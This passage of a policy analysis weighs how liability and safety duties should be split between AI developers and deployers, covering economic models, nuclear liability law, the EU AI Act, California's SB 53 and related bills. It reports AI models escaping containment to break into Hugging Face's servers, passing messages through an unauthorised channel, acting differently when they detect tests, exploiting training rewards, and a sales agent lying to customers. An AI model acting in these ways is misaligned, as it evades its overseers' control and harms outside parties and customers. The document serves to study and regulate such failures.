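With these numbers, splitting the loss between them doesn't solve the problem either. If each paid half, the limits would save the deployer only $5,000, so it would not spend $8,000 on them. The deployer would have to bear at least 80% of the loss for the limits to be worthwhile, and the developer at least 21% to keep paying for the fix once the limits were in place. Those shares total 101%, so no split would give both companies enough reason to act. A legal duty on each company to take its own precaution would secure both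 precautions, which is a strong reason to share obligations however the law later divides the loss.

### A count of workplace incidents

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few attempts to work out from real incidents which party was at fault. The researchers started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5, they picked out those that happened at work and matched them to specific job tasks, such as drafting a legal document. This left 214 incidents. Some involved several tasks, and counting each task separately gave 482 "task occurrences".

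They also asked 202 workers which traits they would want in AI for these tasks, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "imaginative" and "practical". They called an AI system misaligned if it had a trait that workers would not prefer. They used GPT-5 to judge from the news reports whether the system had shown the unwanted trait and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this test, misaligned AI caused 179 of the 214 incidents and 378 of the task occurrences.

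To assign fault, the researchers put the same questions to 197 developers. If developers preferred the trait that workers didn't want, the researchers treated the developers as potentially responsible. They put 293 of the 378 occurrences (77.5%, although the paper's text gives 73.6%) in this group and attributed the other 85 to other causes. Developers' potential share ranged from 79% in human resources to 44% in customer service.

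These figures need a lot of caution because the study defines misalignment very broadly. The most common complaint, in 58.8% of the misaligned cases, was that the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". A model that invents a court case for a lawyer is making an error in the ordinary sense, but the study counts it as misaligned for being imaginative.

The evidence of fault is also indirect. As far as the paper reports, the developers who answered the survey did not build the systems in the incidents. The researchers used their answers, which show what developers tend to want, to infer what other developers had done. The study also does not measure how often deployers were at fault, because the group of 85 covers every other cause, including the limits of the technology. In one of its main examples, Amazon used software to dismiss delivery drivers with little human review. Amazon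 was both the developer and the deployer, so the case cannot help divide responsibility between the two.

The study suggests that many failures begin with design choices made before a deployer is involved, but it does not show that developers deserve three quarters of the blame.

### When a safety rule makes a product less safe

Regulators who bind only one party may pick the wrong one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this mathematically. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. The developer first raises the product's safety from zero to a level *a*, at a cost of *a*². The specialist then raises it from *a* to *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². Because the costs are squared, each further step in safety costs a company more than its last. Customers pay more for a safer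 product, and the two companies share the revenue, which equals *b*.

If the two companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.5.

Now a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement lets the developer stop spending on safety altogether and still collect half the revenue. The specialist then has to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market, and it stays because it can still make a very small profit.

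| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but weaker rules reduce safety more. If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak rule of this kind will reduce safety.

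Without the rule, this would not have worked for the developer, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25, leaving a much less safe product and half the revenue. The rule forces the specialist to make up the shortfall.

In the last row of the table, the regulator binds both companies to a higher requirement. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did with no rule. The companies could not have reached this result with a simple promise, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer had spent its money, the specialist would do better by breaking the promise and adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some technology companies ask for regulation.

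The result depends on the model's assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer selling to several competing companies and finds that a minimum standard for either side never lowers safety, though a very strict one can drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining.

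How downstream companies respond seems to matter most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the language model it receives. In Tsoy's, companies already improve a poor language model to the level that suits them, so a weak rule requires only what they would do anyway. Which account is more accurate probably varies by industry. A hospital may well make up for a language model's weaknesses without being told to, while a small shop may not be able to.

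Tsoy finds that the developer may still invest too little in safety, even when its customers would together be willing to pay for more. This is because an improvement helps every customer, but the developer negotiates its fee with each one separately and captures only part of the value. Competing downstream companies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The two models differ on whether weak rules for deployers are harmful or merely useless, but both give reasons not to leave the developer out. Neither was built for the worst cases. In both, companies invest in safety because unsafe products cost them money, but a company whose model attacks a stranger's servers might not lose any customers. Tsoy also expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

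### The case for a single responsible party

Critics of shared duties worry that each party will rely on the others to catch problems, even without intending to shirk. For example, the developer of the model behind a retailer's AI agent may assume that the retailer will review what the agent does, while the retailer assumes that the vendor tested it and the vendor trusts the developer's safety training. Each assumption is reasonable, but nobody checks whether the agent lies about warranties. If one company knew that it alone would be held responsible for the harm, it would have no one else to rely on.

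Bertolini is more concerned with what happens to the victim afterwards. In the study's main example, a man with AI-controlled prosthetic arms drives off the road into an obstacle and dies. He may have made a mistake or missed a maintenance appointment. The arms may have misread his nerve signals, the maintenance company may have done its work badly, or the car may have been faulty. Finding out the cause would be slow and expensive, and his family would have to sue several companies in the hope of including the right one.

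Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any liable party, but Bertolini points out that someone must first show that each party is at least partly liable. The law could instead make every company involved automatically liable, but then each would insure against the same accident and customers would pay for all the policies.

Bertolini would instead make one "operator" of a high-risk system compensate victims, without proof of fault. The operator would normally be the last business in contact with the victim, if that business controlled the system and profited from it. It could then recover the money from others in the value chain. A retailer that had compensated fifty customers for the same defect could bring one large claim against its supplier, though none of the customers would have found it worthwhile to sue the supplier alone.

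The proposal rests partly on doubt about the idea of the least-cost avoider. Bertolini sees no evidence that product liability leads companies to invest more in safety, and thinks reputation and safety regulation are more effective. If so, courts needn't search for the party best able to prevent the harm, and lawmakers can design liability simply to get victims paid. People who think the threat of lawsuits does change companies' behaviour will find this harder to accept, because a developer that never faces victims' claims may feel little pressure. The operator's right to recover its money from the developer is supposed to supply that pressure, but a small retailer that can't negotiate its supplier's terms may be unable to use that right.

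It is also hard to place responsibility on just one party. Bertolini says that each system should have a single operator, but prefers to make both the provider and the deployer liable if lawmakers use the EU AI Act's existing terms. A victim would know which of them to sue by whether they were using a branded product themselves or a business was using the system when the harm occurred. This works well for the retailer's customer, but would have been less useful to Hugging Face, which was not a customer and did not at first know whose models had broken in.

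### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the best-known industry in which the law places all liability on one party. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* describes a nearly worldwide rule, called channelling, that the operator of a nuclear plant alone bears liability for an accident. Suppliers, transporters, subcontractors and consultants do not pay, even if they helped cause it. Some countries bar claims against anyone but the operator. In the United States, victims can sue other companies, but the operator's financial cover also pays for those companies' liability.

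According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's explanatory report, *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the 1960 nuclear liability treaty makes the operator's liability strict and exclusive, and insurers from different countries need uniform rules to pool enough money to cover a disaster. Placing all liability on the operator spares victims from having to find out which part or contractor failed. It also lets suppliers sell to nuclear plants without risking bankruptcy.

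India's 2010 nuclear liability law took a different approach by giving operators a right to recover compensation from suppliers whose defective equipment or poor services had caused an accident. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, this right was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market. India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025 (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). Operators can now generally recover from suppliers only if their contract says so. The think tank CSIS expects in *Back in Play* that the change will let American companies compete for Indian reactor and fuel contracts. Rathore objects in *Shared Liability* (2026) that the old rule had given suppliers an important incentive to make their products safe.

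Both may be right. The Indian experience is good evidence that supplier liability can keep suppliers away, but it is weak evidence about safety, since many of the companies the rule was supposed to make more careful were reluctant to enter the market at all. It is also only loosely relevant to AI, because developers already sell to anyone who will pay.

Trout wants to apply the nuclear model to AI, but only for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly and exclusively liable for these events, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a cap keeps premiums affordable, and that setting it far above, say, $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI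 among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

In both industries, however, accidents may be very rare and very expensive, and victims will usually be strangers with little chance of tracing the cause. For such harms, it makes sense to tell victims in advance whom to sue.

The comparison with nuclear law is difficult because it is unclear who counts as the operator of a language model. Nuclear law makes the company that runs the plant liable, not the company that designed the reactor. The closest equivalent in AI would be the deployer, so a literal copy of nuclear law would protect the developers whom Trout wants to make liable. Trout chooses developers because of the least-cost avoider principle, not because of nuclear law. That choice is easier to defend when a developer runs the model on its own servers and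 can monitor it or shut it down, as a plant operator can. It is much harder to defend when thousands of businesses run their own copies of a downloaded model, since a nuclear plant has one known operator and a fixed location.

Another problem is deciding which harms count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what an insurable "AI incident" is and how much cover different incidents need. Nuclear treaties can define what they cover as harm from radiation released by an installation or its materials, but an AI catastrophe might look like a bank failure or an ordinary cyberattack until somebody investigated. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss and the type of threat. These would help, but a victim might have to argue about them before knowing whom to sue. Most harms that language models cause today, including the retailer's false claims about warranties,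 would fall far below any such threshold.

Nuclear law gives the least support for placing all the duties that apply before an accident on one party. Channelling decides who pays for an accident, but suppliers must still follow safety rules. In the United States, companies that supply safety-related parts to nuclear plants must report serious defects to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even though they are unlikely to pay for an accident. Operators also watch each other through the industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes how the institute once took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. An AI law that copied only the channelling would leave out the rules and inspections meant to prevent accidents.

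## Duties of the developer

Like those nuclear suppliers, developers of the most capable language models have safety duties to carry out before an accident, regardless of who ends up paying for one. Over the life of a model, a developer has to identify how the model might be misaligned, test it, decide under what conditions to stop, secure the model, warn deployers about known failures, monitor the model after release and report what goes wrong.

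### Laws and proposals

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires almost every provider to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information about the model to companies that build on it. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how to comply. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance some other way.

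Three US states have passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature has since amended it. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

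Federal law has no equivalent. In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Neither has become law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

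CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compare most of these rules. The Illinois penalty figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Rules | Status | Coverage | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force (the Code is voluntary) | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 training operations; smaller models by designation | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Not in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
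| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Optional, but the developer must disclose any | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Much as in California | 72 hours | Optional, but the developer must disclose any | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, starts January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
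| Great American AI Act | Draft | As in California, but only developers with revenue above $50 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Audit every six months by a licensed body | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

The FRONTIER Act would also require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

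### Identifying misalignment risks

A developer can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so the first duty is to look for them. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must set thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then assess its models against them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

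- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is mostly a misuse risk, but a misaligned model could do either of the other two without anyone asking it to. The developer must also consider its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

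Checking a model's training early can expose faults in it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. A developer that searched for such rewards before an incident might be able to remove them.

The words "single incident" could exclude harm spread across many victims. Suppose a bookkeeping agent quietly corrupts the accounts of 10,000 small businesses, and each loses $200,000. A developer could argue that the $2 billion total came from 10,000 separate incidents. The Great American AI Act's definition omits the phrase, so the loss would count more clearly. According to CSIS, the EU covers a still wider range of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

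None of the American rules does much about ordinary misalignment. The furniture retailer's agent, which lied to customers about warranties, would fall far below every threshold. A developer could meet all its duties under SB 53 without checking whether its model lies to make a sale. The developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and it may set them too high for its models to reach.

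### Testing before internal use and before release

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must publish a summary of the assessments and their results by the day it deploys the model. The law doesn't specify which tests the developer must run or set a pass mark.

Internal use needs separate treatment because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Illinois also requires developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Great American AI Act would create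 a separate confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a developer's use of its own models. The EU's rules mostly apply to models that a provider puts on the market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model kept inside the company.

Quarterly summaries are slow compared with the pace of these incidents. OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026, and less than two months later the company's models were inside Hugging Face's systems. At the Senate hearing on rogue agents, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended requiring evaluations embedded in development and internal use (Roll Call), which is where these failures occurred.

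Even a careful test can miss a rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that runs 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since 0.9999^1,000 is roughly 0.905. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do the harmful thing about 100 times a day.

More tests help, but not much if the model behaves differently when tested. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as fictional company names or unusually tidy files. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that somebody scores, so a model that can recognise those situations might learn to behave well only in them.

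The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that a model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. One model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised a real system and carried on. Two cases cannot show how common either pattern is, but the first is enough to make test results doubtful evidence of how a model will behave in deployment.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a model lies or breaks into a computer during a test, the developer knows that it can do so in at least some conditions, whereas good behavior shows only how the model acts in the conditions tested. Developers therefore have reason to make tests resemble real work and to keep checking afterwards, but not to abandon testing.

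SB 53 does not require a report when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception. The exception makes sense, because otherwise developers would have to report every time a test provoked deception, and some would test less. But officials may then learn about an early warning only from the summary the developer publishes at release, if the summary mentions it.

### Conditions for stopping

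A developer should decide in advance which serious problems would make it stop, because by the time the results arrive it may be under pressure to continue, having announced a release date and spent a great deal of money. Emails seen by *The New York Times* suggest how this pressure works. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they show OpenAI executives calling for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

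American law leaves the decision to deploy a model largely to the developer. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they reduce risks and review them before deployment, but does not forbid them to deploy a model that fails the review. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have restricted deployment and required developers to be able to shut down a model and its copies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this shutdown requirement, known as the "kill switch". Signatories to the EU Code, by contrast, commit to deciding beforehand what level of risk is acceptable and not going ahead if a model exceeds it.

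Developers sometimes halt a release when no law requires it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But a company can also reverse a voluntary decision. If a large developer materially loosens its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see the change, although they can't undo it.

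A shutdown duty also has a practical limit, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If a model's weights are to be freely available, the developer's last real chance to prevent its use is before release.

### Securing the model

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Someone who tampers with the weights could give the model aims that the developer never finds. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. Every framework CSIS compared includes security duties except a proposal by Anthropic, an omission CSIS calls surprising.

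These duties deal mainly with people breaking into a developer's systems, whereas the incidents of 2026 involved models getting out of them. OpenAI's models were already running with the company's permission when they entered Hugging Face's servers, so no one had to steal a copy first. After the intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

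Containment includes dull work such as checking every route from a test machine to the internet. Anthropic's tests failed at this step. Somebody has to check the machines themselves, because a duty to describe security practices would not necessarily have caught the mistake. Anthropic would have described the machines as offline.

Outsiders can't easily judge a developer's precautions, because SB 53 allows the developer to redact details from published documents to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer must keep the full version for five years and explain the redaction where it can. This is a reasonable compromise, since a complete public account of a developer's defences would help attackers.

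### Telling deployers about known failures

Deployers can guard only against faults they know about. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. California's SB 53 has no close equivalent. It requires a developer to publish a new frontier model's intended uses, any general restrictions, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company before deploying the model. Large developers must also include summaries of their work on catastrophic risk.

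A furniture retailer deploying the model could read all of this and still not learn that the model tends to make false claims when given a sales target. The developer might already know this from testing. A duty to disclose known failures to deployers, including failures that could never kill 50 people, would add little work compared with finding them.

Such a warning can fail because it is too general. Anthropic said its system cards had described both of the tendencies that it later blamed for its models' intrusions. If a developer can publish a warning and not fully act on it in its own tests, a retailer that has never read a system card will probably do worse. A retailer can do little with the warning that "the model may pursue narrow goals too hard." If the developer instead reported that the model lied in, say, 4% of simulated sales conversations when it had a sales target, and in almost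 none when it didn't, the retailer would know to remove the target.

### Monitoring after release

Some failures appear only when large numbers of people use a model for work its developer did not foresee. A developer can find these failures by monitoring how customers use the model, then fix them for everyone at once and learn whether its tests predicted them. The EU Code commits signatories to monitoring models after release. SB 53 has a narrower requirement, that large developers explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It also lets members of the public report such incidents to the state.

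A developer can monitor activity on its own servers, subject to its customers' confidentiality, but not on the machines of a bank that runs a downloaded copy of the model. Even where records exist, someone has to interpret them correctly. OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a monitoring tool had flagged it, and Anthropic's first search for intrusions missed one. Both cases involved the companies' own tests, which are much easier to examine than customers' work.

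The Great American AI Act would use outside auditors to catch some of what a developer overlooks. The auditors might have to issue a supplemental report if unexpected capabilities, new information or major changes to a model cast doubt on an earlier finding that the developer was managing its risks adequately.

### Reporting incidents

An incident report can warn other developers and their customers before the same thing happens to them. It also gives officials better evidence than a company's forecasts. Under the EU Code, developers must file a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

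OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If the reporting period began that day, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, and California's ordinary 15-day rule by 4 August. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, so the usual argument for the longer period, that early reports contain mistakes, is weak in California. A short first report followed by a fuller one would give officials both early notice and accurate information.

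It is doubtful, though, that SB 53 required a report of this intrusion at all. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- death or bodily injury after someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights
- death or bodily injury after a loss of control
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

Nobody appears to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised channel to pass messages, which might count, but OpenAI would also have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

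The federal draft would not require actual harm, so it would be more likely to cover an intrusion like this one. But it leaves out the category for deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A model that hid its activity from its developer without breaking into anything might go unreported. A combination of the two definitions would be better for detecting misalignment than either alone.

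A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not encourage developers to look for incidents. A company that keeps poor records may find few to report, while one that searches hard will look more dangerous than its rivals. California reduces this risk to a company's reputation by exempting the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is required to publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027. This should make companies more candid, but a yearly summary will be little help to a rival laboratory that needs to know promptly how a model escaped. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists what California still needs to do, including getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

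### Which models the duties cover

Almost all of these duties depend first on how much computing power was used to train the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is enough for the EU's presumption of systemic risk but not for California's SB 53. A model trained on that text would need more than a trillion weights to cross the SB 53 threshold.

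SB 53 also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages.

Critics object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a model below the threshold can match one that was above it a few years earlier. A developer can also cheaply give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's answers. California's legislature conceded the general point in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

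The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify dropping the threshold. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, and an outsider can check the estimate afterwards. Nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone tests it, and testing is one of the duties the threshold is supposed to trigger. Computing power works best as a rough way to decide which developers must check their models for dangers.

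A compute threshold needs a way to catch exceptions. In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California relies on its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The legislature would have to act on those recommendations, which might take longer than training the next model.

A revenue threshold can also exclude the wrong companies. The Great American AI Act covers only developers with revenue above $50 million, so it would not cover a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act instead ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Such spending is a closer measure of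 what a company can build.

### Published plans and outside audits

SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they write for themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into something officials can monitor and enforce. One obvious weakness is that an ambitious plan creates more ways to break the law than a modest one, so a developer's lawyers may well advise it to promise less.

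Enforcement is also difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will likely depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher, describing what the law provides as merely "disclosure of intentions".

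Singer and colleagues view SB 53 more favourably, as a way to produce the evidence policymakers need to learn which rules would work. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. A published plan can provide useful evidence even if it changes nothing at first, because researchers can compare it with other companies' plans and with what the developer later does. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

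This defence still depends on someone being able to verify the evidence, and legislators have repeatedly backed away from requiring verification. According to CSIS, they amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require outside evaluators but then removed the requirement, and they dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

Illinois kept its annual audit, which will check whether a large developer has complied with the law. A company could still pass by faithfully following a weak safety plan. The Great American AI Act would go further by requiring auditors to judge whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Auditors would have access to unredacted documents and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities.

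In both cases the developer hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The federal draft would license auditors, so a lenient one could lose its business, but Illinois has no such licences. Sections 111 and 112 of the draft, which contain the developer's duties and the audit requirements, would expire after three years, leaving time for only a few audits before Congress had to renew those sections.

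Penalties vary more than is apparent from the headline figures. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which most of SB 53's duties begin, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue. The EU's 3% fine could reach €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Under the federal draft, a violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless thinks the draft's penalties may be less strict than the states', because the state laws do not clearly cap what a developer can owe for a single day.

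### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI, signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* with President Trump. NPR reports that its four voluntary steps include "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to examine the auditors' reports.

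According to Duball, the accord's controls should monitor both a model's capabilities and its "alignment" and keep it from hacking into other systems. The accord is broader than SB 53 in that respect, since a company that took it seriously would have to look for misalignment that falls well short of catastrophe. It also calls for outside auditors, which Illinois will not require until 2028.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but also sees unanswered questions. Its supporters can argue that companies understand their own models best and can change a practice faster than Congress can change a statute. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

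Critics object that nobody can make the companies keep their word. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim warned at the Senate hearing the next day that voluntary commitments could be "empty declarations". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely on self-policing so soon after the companies had disclosed hacking by their own models. The vague text makes the problem worse, because a company can hardly break a promise of "robust" controls if it decides what "robust" means.

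Such promises can gain legal force indirectly. SB 53 would require a large developer to follow the accord's steps if it wrote them into its published framework. A company that advertised independent audits and never arranged any might also face a claim for deceiving the public. But both routes depend on what the company chooses to publish, and a cautious company could keep the accord out of its framework and advertising.

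The companies have also discussed setting up an industry body to test models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and it works because federal law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to it. An AI body would need similar backing from Congress, because otherwise a developer that disliked its test results could leave.

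## Duties of the deployer

Even a developer that tested its model thoroughly would not know that a furniture retailer had told its sales agent to sell forty warranties a week. The retailer chose that target and could drop it immediately, whereas the developer would have to retrain the model to make it less likely to lie in pursuit of such targets.

The deployer, rather than the developer, usually controls the model's task, the data it works with, the actions it can take, which of those actions need approval, and who monitors it. How much a deployer controls varies a lot. A bank that runs its own copy of a model decides nearly everything except the original training, and may take on the developer's legal role if it fine-tunes the model. A small shop that buys a finished agent may control little more than its instructions and whether to turn it off.

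### From control to duties

The deployer picks the model's task, so it can decide how much damage a misaligned model could do. An agent that drafts replies for a clerk can mislead the clerk, but an agent that sends replies itself can mislead thousands of customers before any employee reads one. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) separates factors that make a failure serious, such as access to sensitive data and whether the agent's actions can be reversed, from factors that make it likely, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

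A deployer can judge fairly well how serious a model's misbehavior would be, even without understanding the model. It knows, for example, that it can reschedule a meeting but can't unsend an email. Judging seriousness is a good place to start, since nobody can reliably estimate how likely a model is to misbehave in a particular business.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

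The principle is sensible, but sorting actions by whether they can be undone is harder than it looks. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but it can't recover whatever the impostor copied in the meantime.

Because deployers control an agent's permissions, they can reasonably be given a duty to limit them. The retailer instructed its complaints agent not to close complaints without the customer's confirmation, but it could instead have set up its software to reject such closures. IMDA recommends fixed limits of this kind over written instructions, and says an agent should get only the access its task requires. Fixed limits are especially useful against misalignment because they don't depend on what the model is trying to achieve. They still need testing because they can fail, as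 when OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them.

Unlike the developer, the deployer can see and record what its payment system did after the agent acted, so it is best placed to keep logs. These should include which versions of the model and instructions were running. The deployer also has to investigate unusual figures, such as the complaints agent's closure rate.

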